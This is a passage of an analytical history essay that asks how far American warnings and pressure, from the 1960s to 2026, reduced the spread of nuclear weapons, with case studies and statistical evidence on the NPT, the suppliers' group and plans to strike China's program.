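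Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, secretly told the Japanese that Washington would rather they did not ratify, because he wanted to keep China guessing about their intentions. He changed this advice after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. Japan therefore went several years with little American pressure and no binding treaty, and still did not start a weapons program.

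The American guarantee probably mattered a good deal, since the academics would have had to weigh the risks differently if Japan had faced China alone. But the alliance dated from the early 1950s, so most of its effect counts as forecasting error rather than as a result of the warnings. In the 1960s, the United States added a presidential assurance to its existing promise.

### India

India had the strongest security reason to want a guarantee but was also the hardest country to give one to. After China's nuclear test, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri raised the idea of a nuclear shield with the British government. In April 1967 his successor, Indira Gandhi, sent her secretary, L. K. Jha, to Moscow, Washington and other capitals to ask for a commitment.

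Gandhi's government wanted a security guarantee from both superpowers, because an alliance with one would have ended India's policy of nonalignment. Neither the Soviet leaders nor Rusk and McNamara wanted to commit themselves openly to fight China on India's behalf. A joint guarantee also required the Indians to believe that two rivals would act together in a crisis. The effort produced only a general UN resolution in June 1968, and India refused to sign the treaty that month.

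Hughes's analysts had expected roughly this in 1965. They thought India would probably sign if Pakistan did and both superpowers gave satisfactory assurances, but that otherwise there was a good chance it would refuse. They also thought it was risky to ask India to sign, because a debate about the treaty might end with a decision to build a bomb. Supporters of a bomb were considerably stronger in the ruling Congress Party than they had been in 1963.

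India's technical work stopped and started mostly for domestic reasons. In late 1964 Shastri let Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy program, study an underground explosion for peaceful purposes. Bhabha died in a plane crash in January 1966. His successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed the project and halted it, though some scientists soon resumed work on a design. Sarabhai died at the end of 1971. Gandhi approved building a device in 1972, and her scientists exploded it on 18 May 1974.

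American pressure on India in those years was weak and often concerned other issues. Johnson held back food shipments in the mid-1960s to make India reform its farming and tone down its criticism of the Vietnam War. In 1970 the Nixon administration warned India that it would regard a nuclear explosion as a misuse of American heavy water in the Canadian-supplied reactor. A year later, during India's war with Pakistan, it sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal and suspended much of its aid to India, which left less aid to threaten to cut. The Gilpatric Committee's plan of assurance, prestige and aid was never properly tried, so India's test does not show that the plan would have failed. Sarabhai's opposition probably did more than American pressure to delay the test until 1974.

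### Israel

The United States pressed Israel hard in 1963 but failed to stop its nuclear weapons program. Kennedy wrote to Ben-Gurion, and then to his successor, Levi Eshkol, demanding regular American visits to the Dimona reactor and warning that American support for Israel could otherwise suffer. Eshkol agreed, and the visits took place roughly once a year from 1964 to 1969.

The visitors did not find the underground plant, built with French help, where Israel extracted plutonium. In July 1965 Hughes's analysts still believed that Israel had no such plant.

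The United States also had less to withdraw from Israel than from West Germany. It had no troops in Israel and no defense treaty with it, and until 1967 France supplied most of Israel's advanced aircraft. When the United States became a major supplier, it used the weapons mainly as an inducement. It sold Israel tanks in 1965 and attack aircraft in 1966 in return for a promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968 a Pentagon official, Paul Warnke, tried to make the sale of Phantom fighters depend on Israel's signing the NPT, but Johnson would not hold up the sale. By then Israel had its first bombs, and in 1969 Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce them.

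Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, describe research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller that gives a more favorable account of this. After failing to stop Israel's bomb, American officials worked to keep it hidden so that other countries would feel less pressure to follow, which may have helped with Egypt. But Macdonald suspects that Washington would have gone further, perhaps by linking the Phantoms to the treaty, if Israel had been less valuable. Israel's case supports Waltz's view fairly well, since a government that feared for its survival accepted the risk of losing American support.

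### Australia

Australia had asked Britain about buying nuclear weapons in the late 1950s. Its interest revived after Britain announced it would withdraw most of its forces from Southeast Asia. John Gorton, who became prime minister in January 1968, disliked the NPT and doubted that the United States would always come to Australia's aid. When Rusk visited in April, he found Gorton a stubborn critic of the treaty. Gorton's government also planned a power reactor at Jervis Bay, south of Sydney, partly because it could produce plutonium for weapons.

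Australia signed the treaty in February 1970, after American officials had explained at length what it would and would not prohibit. Signing changed very little. Gorton did not ratify the treaty, and the reactor project went ahead until his successor, William McMahon, shelved it in 1971 because of its cost. Gough Whitlam's Labor government, elected in December 1972, ratified the treaty the following month.

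From then on, Australia was legally obliged not to build a bomb and to accept inspections of its nuclear material. A later government that wanted a bomb would have had to break the treaty or leave it. But by 1973 no reactor was under construction, and the new government did not want one for weapons. The treaty made binding a decision that Australia had already reached because of an election and concerns about cost.

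### Does the treaty restrain its members?

Much of the treaty's effect came too late to explain the number of nuclear-armed states in 1975. It entered into force in March 1970, and several of the countries that had worried American officials took years to ratify it.

| Country | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | July 1968 | January 1969 |
| Sweden | August 1968 | January 1970 |
| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 |
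| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 |
| Switzerland | November 1969 | March 1977 |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 |
| Australia | February 1970 | January 1973 |

In Asterisk, Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". A bomb project took years, so a government that wanted a weapon by 1975 would usually have had to start before the treaty took effect in 1970. Signing the treaty did carry some political weight even before ratification.

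*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes thirteen earlier statistical studies. Six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

For their 2016 article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, based on its other characteristics. They then compared members with very similar nonmembers. In a given year, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent for nonmembers and 1.14 percent for members, a reduction of about 83 percent.

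That is a large effect, but it implies few extra bombs by 1975 without the treaty. Canada, Norway, Sweden and Australia, the four Western countries on McNamara's list that joined early enough to matter, had about 21 years of membership among them between 1970 and 1975. Multiplying 21 by the difference of 5.5 percentage points gives about 1.2. The treaty therefore prevented roughly one program in these countries if the percentages are chances of starting a program, or about one year of one program if they are chances of having one under way. Either way, most such programs would not have produced a bomb by 1975.

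This calculation assumes that the average effect applied equally to Norway and Australia and held in the treaty's first years. Kaplow gives reason to doubt the second assumption in *Research*, a collection of summaries of his work. In a 2024 article, he tested statistical models built on one period against data from others and found that the causes of proliferation had changed over time.

An earlier study of his, from 2022, suggests that the treaty's effect may have been weaker at first. Using data on weapons programs from 1968 to 2010, he found that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations recently. His explanation is that governments keep the bargain as long as they see others apparently keeping it. When the treaty took effect in 1970, they had no record of each other's compliance to judge by.

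The treaty may also have encouraged some proliferation. Kaplow and Robert Brown studied the technical help that the IAEA has given its members since 1972 and found that countries that received help with producing or processing nuclear fuel were more likely to seek weapons. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Kaplow still argues that the treaty slowed proliferation overall, but he acknowledges that governments punished violations inconsistently and that the treaty encouraged some members to build up the means to make a bomb.

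Coe and Vaynman reach a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of bargaining between the superpowers and other countries. They tested the model on cases in which countries failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and found that the United States and the Soviet Union reacted as it predicted. The model implies that the treaty and its enforcement "substantially reduced proliferation". But the cases show only how Washington and Moscow behaved, so any estimate of how many bombs that behavior prevented depends on whether the model is right about the countries they were trying to restrain.

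### Who signs a promise not to build a bomb

All of these studies face the problem that countries choose whether to join the treaty. A government with no interest in a bomb gives up nothing by signing and gets civilian technology and a good reputation. One that wants a bomb has reason to stay out, as India, Israel and Pakistan did. Members could therefore have fewer weapons programs even if the treaty had no effect.

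Suppose that 80 of 100 countries don't want a bomb, and all of them sign the treaty. Of the 20 that do want one, ten sign and ten stay out, and half of each group start a program. The treaty has no effect here. Yet about 6 percent of members (five of 90) have a program, compared with 50 percent of nonmembers (five of ten). Someone who compared only these rates would conclude that the treaty cut the risk by almost nine-tenths.

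Fuhrmann and Lupu's matching reduces this bias, but only as far as their data capture what governments want. CSIS points out that a government planning to build a bomb will try to look like one that isn't. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden difference between members and nonmembers would have to be quite large to reverse their result. That is reassuring, but members and nonmembers could differ that much in how strongly they want a bomb.

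The data are also limited. Few countries have built a bomb, and scholars disagree about when many of the secret programs began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the result. Miller notes that many datasets leave out West Germany's interest in the bomb. If American pressure did prevent a German bomb, a study based on those data would miss one of the main successes of American policy.

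CSIS concludes that it may never be possible to isolate the treaty's effect, because countries did not join at random. For the 1960s, case histories are better evidence than statistics. In West Germany, Japan and Australia, the treaty mostly formalized restraint that had other causes.

### Was this American policy all along?

In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that the United States had been trying to stop other countries from getting the bomb since the beginning of the nuclear age. If he is right, the warnings of the 1960s deserve less credit for what it achieved. He uses "inhibition" to mean efforts to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the damage when those efforts fail. The tools included treaties, alliances, sanctions and even preventive attack, and Washington used them on friends as well as enemies. It wanted to protect itself from nuclear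 attack and to keep its freedom of action, which any new arsenal would reduce.

There is good early evidence that the United States did not need a forecast of twenty-five nuclear-armed states to act against proliferation. Soon after the Second World War, as Anderson and colleagues point out, the United States cut off the nuclear cooperation it had promised Britain, although British scientists had helped build the first bombs.

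The 1950s fit less well. In Maddux and Macdonald's forum, the Italian historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that Eisenhower began sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies after the alliance's crises of 1956 and 1957. The policy was partly intended to keep the allies from building their own, but it made some of them more interested in nuclear weapons. American control over the shared weapons became loose enough to worry a congressional committee that inspected the bases in 1960. Macdonald adds that if alliances, civilian reactors, weapons stationed abroad and a proposed joint fleet all count as inhibition, it is hard to say what would not count.

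Gavin himself describes a "dramatic shift" in the mid-1960s, when Washington became willing to make major sacrifices to stop proliferation. He attributes it to several causes, including China's bomb and West Germany's interest in getting one. Nuti thinks the main cause was the growth of Soviet forces. While the United States was almost safe from attack, it could let allies handle its weapons at little risk to itself. Once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, an ally that started a nuclear war could get Americans killed, so Washington wanted every weapon under central control.

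Under either explanation, the forecasts themselves had little effect. If Gavin is right about the years before 1963, American policies were already holding down the number of nuclear states when Kennedy spoke, and their effect belongs in C. If Nuti is right, Washington would have tightened its policy in the 1960s anyway because of Soviet missiles, and the effect belongs in C − W. The warning itself made prevention seem more urgent, and perhaps more feasible, to officials who already had other reasons to want it.

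### How many more by 1975?

The table gives rough odds that each country would have had a usable nuclear weapon by 1975 if its alliances had continued but the United States and others had made no new effort to prevent it after March 1963. These odds are judgments based on the histories above and on Sweden's, and another reader could reasonably disagree with any of them.

| Country | Low estimate | High estimate |
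|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Sweden | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| India | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Japan | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Australia | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| All others together | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Expected number of extra states | 0.34 | 2.00 |

Israel is left out because it got the bomb anyway. India is included because its 1974 device was not yet a usable weapon. If India is already counted as a nuclear-armed state in 1975, it drops out and the totals fall to about 0.2 and 1.7. The last group includes Italy, Switzerland and Egypt, and its high estimate allows for countries that might have followed Germany or Sweden in building a bomb.

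The figure for West Germany is low partly because, without a push for a treaty, the United States might have gone ahead with the Multilateral Force (MLF). That would have given the Germans a share in a fleet whose missiles they could not fire without American consent, without adding to the number of nuclear-armed states.

A reasonable estimate is that zero to three more states would have had nuclear weapons by 1975 without American pressure and the treaty, with one as the best single guess. Most likely little would have changed, but because states' decisions were linked, there was a small chance that one European bomb would have led to several. Even three more states would have brought the 1975 total to only nine or ten, well below Kennedy's fifteen.

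The warning's share of the effect is harder to estimate. Britain, the Soviet Union and China's test would have pushed Washington toward much the same policy without it, so it seems fair to guess that the warning accounts for less than half of the effect, or well under one state kept from building the bomb.

These estimates depend heavily on Sweden and West Germany, where the evidence is about what governments considered, not what they had decided. They also depend on the date, because a Swedish or Australian program that began around 1970 might not have produced a bomb until 1980. The response could therefore have prevented more by 1980 than the 1975 count shows.

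## Did the same thing happen after India's test in 1974?

American intelligence agencies did not anticipate India's test of 18 May 1974, as the National Security Archive notes. Within five weeks, officials in Washington were again writing about a chain reaction of proliferation. Like Kennedy's, their forecasts were too high, and the United States again acted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But this time at least two of the governments it pressed, South Korea's and Taiwan's, were working toward a bomb.

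### "Perhaps as many as ten"

The first warning came in the NSC Under Secretaries Committee's *U.S. Non-Proliferation Policy*, which senior officials from several departments had drafted by 21 June. They wrote that India's test could start a chain reaction in which "perhaps as many as ten" more countries would gain some ability to make nuclear weapons or set off "peaceful" nuclear explosions. A country could therefore count toward the ten without having a usable weapon. The main text names only seven possible newcomers: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa and Taiwan.

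The officials thought a chain reaction was most likely if the United States responded quietly, as they said it had so far. This forecast was therefore conditional too. They spent most of the paper arguing that the spread could still be slowed, and they thought even a delay would be worthwhile. The most likely candidates were three to ten years from a first test. Only a few countries sold the equipment for making bomb material, and nearly all of them opposed proliferation. Japan and West Germany could build large numbers of weapons, but they had strong political reasons not to and relied on American protection and reactor fuel.

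Winston Lord, the State Department's head of policy planning, sent a similar paper to Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state. It also warned of a possible chain reaction, according to Jonas Schneider's chapter in Wenger and colleagues. Schneider writes that Kissinger went further and considered more proliferation "probably inevitable" whatever Washington did.

The transcript of their meeting on 12 July, the State Department's *The Secretary's Analytic Staff Meeting* (1974), is less definite. Lord had just said that the spread would be all but inevitable only if governments did nothing. Kissinger replied that he was "willing to postulate the opposite", that it was probably inevitable even if governments acted, and that the United States should still try to slow it down. He seems to have been granting the point so that the meeting could discuss what to do. Later he did say that he considered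 the spread of civilian nuclear power inevitable.

Kissinger also questioned Lord's claim, which had been one of the Gilpatric Committee's main arguments, that American influence would shrink as more countries got the bomb. He was still prepared to act. Fred Iklé, the director of ACDA, told him that the realistic aim was a delay of ten to fifteen years.

### The agencies join in

In 1964 the intelligence agencies had been much less worried about proliferation than the Gilpatric Committee, but ten years later their views were closer to those of the officials writing policy. The U.S. intelligence community's *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) described the old technical and economic barriers to a bomb as steadily falling. Schneider dates this estimate to December, after Kissinger had chosen his response, but the CIA dates it to 23 August, early enough to have influenced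 him.

| Country | Estimate of August 1974 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Already has nuclear weapons | Correct |
| India | Likely to make weapons secretly, unless a superpower dissuades it | No significant arsenal for years; tested again in 1998 |
| Taiwan | Probably on course to develop nuclear weapons | No bomb |
| Argentina | Even chance, without strong international pressure | No bomb |
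| Japan | Agencies disagreed | No bomb |
| South Africa | Only if a serious threat emerged from its neighbors, which was highly unlikely in the 1970s | Built six weapons |
| Pakistan | Strong motive, but at least a decade away without outside help | Tested in 1998 |
| Iran | Strong motive, but at least a decade away without outside help | No bomb |
| Brazil, Egypt, South Korea, Spain | At least a decade away without outside help | No bomb |

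The agencies had stopped worrying about most of the countries on McNamara's list. They thought it would take something like the breakup of the major alliances for West Germany, Sweden, Canada or Italy to build a bomb. Most of them agreed that only a clear new threat would change Japan's policy, but the intelligence chiefs of the Air Force and Navy saw a strong chance that Japanese leaders would decide they needed nuclear weapons, perhaps in the early 1980s.

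According to Asterisk, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired the bomb since 1974. The agencies had listed South Africa and Pakistan among their candidates, but not North Korea.

They were also much more explicit about policy than in the 1960s. They wrote that the number of new nuclear-armed states would depend mainly on politics, including what the superpowers and the exporters of nuclear technology did. They gave Argentina an even chance only if strong international pressure did not stop the spread elsewhere. Governments did increase the pressure, so Argentina's failure to build a bomb doesn't clearly show that the estimate was wrong.

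The agencies' boldest forecast was about Taiwan. They believed its government was running a small nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years. Schneider objects that they admitted having "no reliable information" about Taiwan's plans, and that they partly assumed its leaders would want a bomb because their engineers were getting closer to one. His criticism of the reasoning seems right, but the conclusion was much better than the 1950s forecasts about Canada and Italy. Taiwan's government was interested in a bomb, and the agencies expected its decision to depend heavily on what the United States did.

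In 1966 the agencies had expected only India to start a weapons program in the next several years. A year after India's test, as Yusuf points out, the CIA was listing ten potential new nuclear-armed states. But the agencies were also answering a different question. The U.S. intelligence community's update, *Memorandum to Holders of Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 4-1-74* (1975), gave the earliest dates when countries such as Taiwan, Pakistan and South Korea could technically have a nuclear device. McNamara's table had included a similar column, and both were equally easy to misread as forecasts.

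### The suppliers' club

India had made its plutonium in a Canadian-supplied reactor with American heavy water, so the obvious response was to tighten the rules on nuclear exports. The NPT required safeguards on exported nuclear material and equipment, but it did not ban the sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology to non-nuclear states. France, a major exporter, had not signed the treaty, so customers could buy from France if other exporters insisted on strict conditions.

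In August 1974 Iklé and Lord, in *U.S. Policy on Nuclear Proliferation*, proposed a conference of the exporting countries. They offered Kissinger a choice between a quiet meeting of the seven main suppliers and a larger, more public one that would have to include India. He chose the quiet one on 7 September. He told his staff that the United States had less to fear from new arsenals than other countries did, and that he didn't want it "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

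The French worried about joining a cartel of rich nuclear countries and that the others would gang up on them. Kissinger won them over by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus. This also gave France a veto, and the group did not require its customers to put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. In the autumn of 1975 the seven governments (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada) agreed on guidelines. The governments would show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, consult each other about sensitive sales, and require safeguards on a list of items.

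This was the beginning of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its guidelines were voluntary and could not prevent a country from developing the technology on its own. The members stopped meeting in 1978 because they disagreed about what to do next, and started again only after the Gulf War, when they learned how much Iraq had bought.

Schneider thinks the group can be traced directly to the forecasts. The documents do show a clearer link than they do between the Gilpatric Committee and the NPT, since Iklé and Lord based their proposal partly on other departments' comments on the draft that warned of ten more states. But as with the NPT, officials had thought of the remedy before they made the forecast. On 25 March 1974, nearly two months before India's test, the Under Secretaries Committee suggested talks with other suppliers about enrichment and reprocessing. Kissinger approved such talks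 on 3 June, before the committee had drafted its warning.

The test and the alarm that followed led Kissinger to back the idea. In June 1974 one of his deputies, Joseph Sisco, was still complaining that the subject had lost high-level support under Nixon. By September Kissinger was personally deciding whom to invite to the conference.

### South Korea and Taiwan

In the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn one of its two divisions from South Korea, President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons program. He planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials found out and warned him that he was risking the alliance and loans for a power reactor. Canada, which was also selling him a reactor, pressured him as well. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and canceled the plant in January 1976.

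Taiwan had already joined the NPT, but it was losing international standing as Washington improved relations with Beijing. Lord told Kissinger at the July meeting that the United States supplied the fuel for six reactors there and that cutting it off would have a tremendous impact. In 1976 Taiwan promised the United States not to reprocess spent fuel, and the following year the Americans made it stop work that looked suspicious. In 1988 they made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor, after a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States.

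Taiwan and South Korea are probably the best examples of American pressure preventing a bomb, but the forecasts deserve less credit for South Korea. The agencies had estimated that South Korea was at least a decade from a weapon, in the same group as Spain, and Washington acted because it found out about Park's plans.

The results elsewhere were worse. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary compares South Korea with Iran, Pakistan and West Germany's nuclear sales to Brazil, and calls the American record mixed. He blames Washington's competing interests and finds that deeper trends usually influenced these governments more than American diplomacy did.

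Pakistan is the clearest failure because the warning was so specific. The Under Secretaries Committee recommended stopping Pakistan from buying a reprocessing plant and considering a security assurance. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the ambassador to India, told Kissinger there might be less than six months to act. France eventually backed out of the sale, but Pakistan was also working on gas centrifuges, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had brought from the Netherlands, and it built its first bombs with enriched uranium. Officials had watched the plutonium route more closely and did not catch Pakistan's centrifuge work in time, although forecasters had worried about centrifuges since 1961.

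### Sanctions that work by not being used

At the July meeting, Lord suggested telling governments that building a bomb would damage their relations with the United States. Kissinger doubted that this would persuade anyone important. He pointed out that Washington would not abandon a country that mattered to it just because the country had gone nuclear.

Congress made the threat more believable by giving officials like Kissinger less discretion. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off most American aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing equipment without strict safeguards. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 tightened the rule on reprocessing and extended the penalties to non-nuclear states that exploded a device. Presidents could still waive the penalties, and after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States resumed aid to Pakistan because it needed Pakistan's help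 there.

Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions worked better than imposing them. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that these laws made the threat credible. In his dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he tested the threat's effect by comparing countries according to how much they depended on the United States. After the sanctions policies began, dependent countries were less likely to seek a bomb. He concludes that this deterrent effect largely explains why fewer countries have started programs over time.

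Suppose, for example, that ten governments want a bomb. Eight rely on American trade or protection, and the threat of sanctions persuades them not to start. The other two have little to lose, so they start anyway and continue after Washington imposes sanctions. Anyone who looked only at the sanctions imposed would see two failures, even though the threat of sanctions had prevented eight of the ten programs.

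The record would look the same if those eight governments had never wanted a bomb. Miller's comparison of dependent and independent countries before and after the laws helps to separate the two possibilities. It doesn't fully separate the effect of sanctions from that of other changes around the same time, such as the suppliers' rules and the growing membership of the NPT, because dependent countries were also more exposed to those changes.

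Miller argues from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can also stop a program that has already begun, if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. South Korea fits this description too. But Park canceled his reprocessing plant before either law existed, so a determined administration could make a credible threat without help from Congress.

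### Is 1974 better evidence than 1965?

By about 1990, two more countries, South Africa and Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or could quickly assemble them. The upper limit in the Under Secretaries Committee's paper was ten. If American and international pressure stopped South Korea, Taiwan, and either Argentina or Brazil, there would have been five newcomers without it, half the upper limit. On this rather generous count, prevention explains three of the eight missing states and forecasting error explains the other five.

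Three out of eight is still a much larger share than for Kennedy's forecast, where prevention probably accounts for about one state in a gap of at least eight. The evidence for prevention is also more direct. South Korea's president had decided to seek a bomb, and he gave up the plant he needed after the Americans threatened him. For Sweden and West Germany in the 1960s, historians have to guess what the governments would have done if they had reached a final decision.

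In other ways 1974 is a weaker test. The forecast was vaguer than Kennedy's, because "some nuclear weapons capability" could mean almost anything short of a bomb. The agencies also knew less about the countries they now suspected than they had about allies in Europe, and their reactor forecasts were too high. The Indian explosion was also alarming in itself, because even without a forecast of ten more nuclear-armed states, Washington could see that Pakistan would want a bomb.

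The second case therefore supports a modest version of the self-defeating forecast. Warnings can help prevent particular bombs when someone already wants to build them and the country issuing the threats has something to take away. The case does not support the idea that all ten states, or even close to ten, were on their way to building a bomb.

### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

Sixty years after the Gilpatric report, a Belfer Center task force tried to repeat the exercise in *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025). Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, led the task force with Meghan O'Sullivan and Tino Cuéllar. Its members included former senators, a former acting director of the CIA and Francis Gavin, whose history of the Gilpatric Committee did much to establish the committee's reputation. The task force says the committee inspired its method of settling general principles before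 working out particular policies.

They considered everything from tolerating some new arsenals to opposing all of them and, like Gilpatric's group, unanimously concluded that the United States should oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to friends as well as enemies. Their forecast was more careful. They thought fears of a cascade were probably overstated, since the cost, the time, and the risk of sanctions or attack would deter most governments, but they considered it plausible that three to five more states would seek nuclear weapons in the next decade. About two dozen states have sought a bomb without getting one, so the forecast could come true without changing the number of nuclear-armed states. The word "plausible", like Kennedy's "may", also doesn't specify how likely the outcome is.

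Many of the proposals would have been familiar in 1965. The task force wanted the United States to strengthen its commitments to allies while getting them to do more for their own defense. It also wanted the United States to work with Russia and China where they still shared an interest in preventing proliferation, and to keep the bargains behind the NPT, including efforts toward disarmament. Its other proposals included more American nuclear exports and more money for the agencies that work on proliferation.

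Iran was the most urgent case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then expelled the international inspectors. The task force thought the attack had set the program back but might have convinced Iranian leaders that they needed a bomb. Iran reportedly still had uranium enriched to 60 percent, which could be used in a crude weapon, and probably some advanced centrifuges. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The dispute over inspections was still unresolved in November.

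The task force thought that, apart from Iran, the states most likely to seek a bomb were American allies and partners. It found no public evidence that any of them had decided to build one, but people in Seoul, Warsaw and Berlin were discussing alternatives to American protection. In January 2023 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might build its own weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later the United States gave South Korea a larger role in nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT. Washington had made West Germany a similar offer in 1966. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said Poland should look into nuclear weapons, and President Emmanuel Macron of France offered to discuss extending French protection to other European countries.

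The task force supported several of President Donald Trump's aims, including a nuclear agreement with Iran. But it warned that by raising doubts about American commitments, the government could lead allies to reconsider their rejection of nuclear weapons, and that cuts to federal agencies were weakening its ability to respond.

This has some precedent. Park's program followed an American troop withdrawal, and Taiwan's fear of isolation grew as Washington courted Beijing. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé warned President Gerald Ford that the United States would look "co-responsible" for further proliferation because it had such close ties to several of the countries on the verge of it. But in the 1970s Washington could frighten South Korea by threatening to withdraw protection that Park still wanted and mostly trusted.

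That threat is weaker against an ally that already expects to lose American protection. The United States has also lost some of its other leverage. At the July 1974 meeting Herman Pollack, who ran the State Department's science bureau, told Kissinger that a country such as Egypt would depend on its American reactor supplier for about fifteen years, after which the assurances would get "very watery". Russia is now by far the largest exporter of nuclear technology, according to the task force, and its nuclear cooperation with the United States has almost stopped. In 1974 the Soviet Union was one of the first governments Kissinger wanted to consult.

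## What harm can such warnings do?

If a forecaster is sure that one country's bomb will lead to several more, destroying the first one starts to look worthwhile. In 1963 and 1964 senior American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program.

### Plans to strike China

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy told the CIA director that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable", and that the United States should be ready to take "some form of action" unless the Chinese gave up their program. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified papers to trace what followed.

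In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways of forcing China to accept a test ban. The list included diplomacy, propaganda, sabotage, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air strikes on nuclear sites, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected target. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called open force "unrealistic". He thought that China might sign under pressure and then cheat, and that an American attack could escalate, though the risk would be much lower if the Soviet Union cooperated.

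Kennedy was already hoping for Soviet help. When his envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban, Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant bombing. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He expected a nuclear-armed China to become more restrained, because in his experience the countries without the bomb "shouted the loudest".

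In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed commando raids. Kennedy doubted that planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without Chinese defenses shooting them down. The two governments still agreed to set up a group to study the idea. By mid-December the Joint Chiefs also had a plan for conventional air strikes. It required a great many sorties, which is probably why the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

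Baotou would have been the wrong target. American analysts thought it had a reactor making plutonium for China's first bomb, but it had no such reactor, and the bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou. They thought the Lanzhou plant was unfinished, but it had produced its first satisfactory weapons material by mid-January 1964. Destroying Baotou would have done some damage, because it did process uranium, but even a completely successful raid could have risked a war without stopping the test.

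Robert Johnson, the State Department's expert on the Chinese bomb, finished a study of the options in April 1964. He thought a successful strike would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But the United States might not know about every site. Destroying the known ones would delay China by perhaps four or five years, and it would probably rebuild underground in that time. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Other countries would see an unprovoked attack as proof that Washington could not accept China as a major power. He concluded that a Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks".

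He could say this because he had already spent more than a year studying what China would do with a bomb. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study of October 1963 described the bomb's military value to China as a deterrent against attack on Chinese territory. After reading Robert Johnson's work, White House aide Robert Komer told Bundy that there was less reason to attack China if it was going to remain cautious.

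On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's top advisers decided they would rather let China test than have the United States attack alone and without provocation. They would consider striking China's nuclear sites if the two countries were already fighting for another reason. The president, who was running for election as the peace candidate, agreed. Bundy then asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for a private talk about the problem, as he had in May 1963. Dobrynin seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted.

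According to Lavoy, Rusk later said the idea of military action "never got anywhere when it reached the top levels". This is true of the final decision but understates how far officials went, with a strike plan, a joint study group with Taiwan and at least three approaches to Moscow. The idea still had support after the test. In December 1964 George Rathjens, on the Gilpatric Committee's staff, disputed Robert Johnson's conclusion and, according to Burr, thought a successful attack could discourage other countries from following China.

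China behaved much better than Kennedy had feared. On the day of its test, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Gavin points out that Mao's China had a worse record than the "rogue" states that later alarmed Washington. It had fought American troops in Korea and attacked India, and Mao had talked about prevailing in a nuclear war. Yet China built few weapons in the following decades, was deterred from using them, and soon became an informal American ally.

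Burr notes that no officials in 1964 seem to have foreseen China's apparent later role in supplying other countries with nuclear and missile technology. In 2013 Hymans thought China might be on its way to having enough bombs to destroy civilization. But a strike that gained four or five years would probably not have prevented either danger.

The forecasts of proliferation were only partly responsible for these plans. Kennedy called a Chinese bomb intolerable a month before he received McNamara's list of possible nuclear states, and he also worried about China as an enemy in its own right. Still, the prospect that a Chinese bomb would lead other countries to build their own was one of the main arguments for a strike. Someone who issues such a warning can make force less tempting by estimating, as Robert Johnson did, how much harm the new arsenal would do and comparing it with the drawbacks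 of each way of stopping it.

### The invasion of Iraq

In 2003 the United States went to war in Iraq, and John Mueller largely blames the fear of proliferation. In his chapter of Sokolski's *Should We Let the Bomb Spread?* (2016), he writes that the war caused well over 100,000 deaths, more than the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined. He also blames the economic sanctions of the previous 13 years for hundreds of thousands of deaths, though he acknowledges that other researchers dispute the studies behind that figure.

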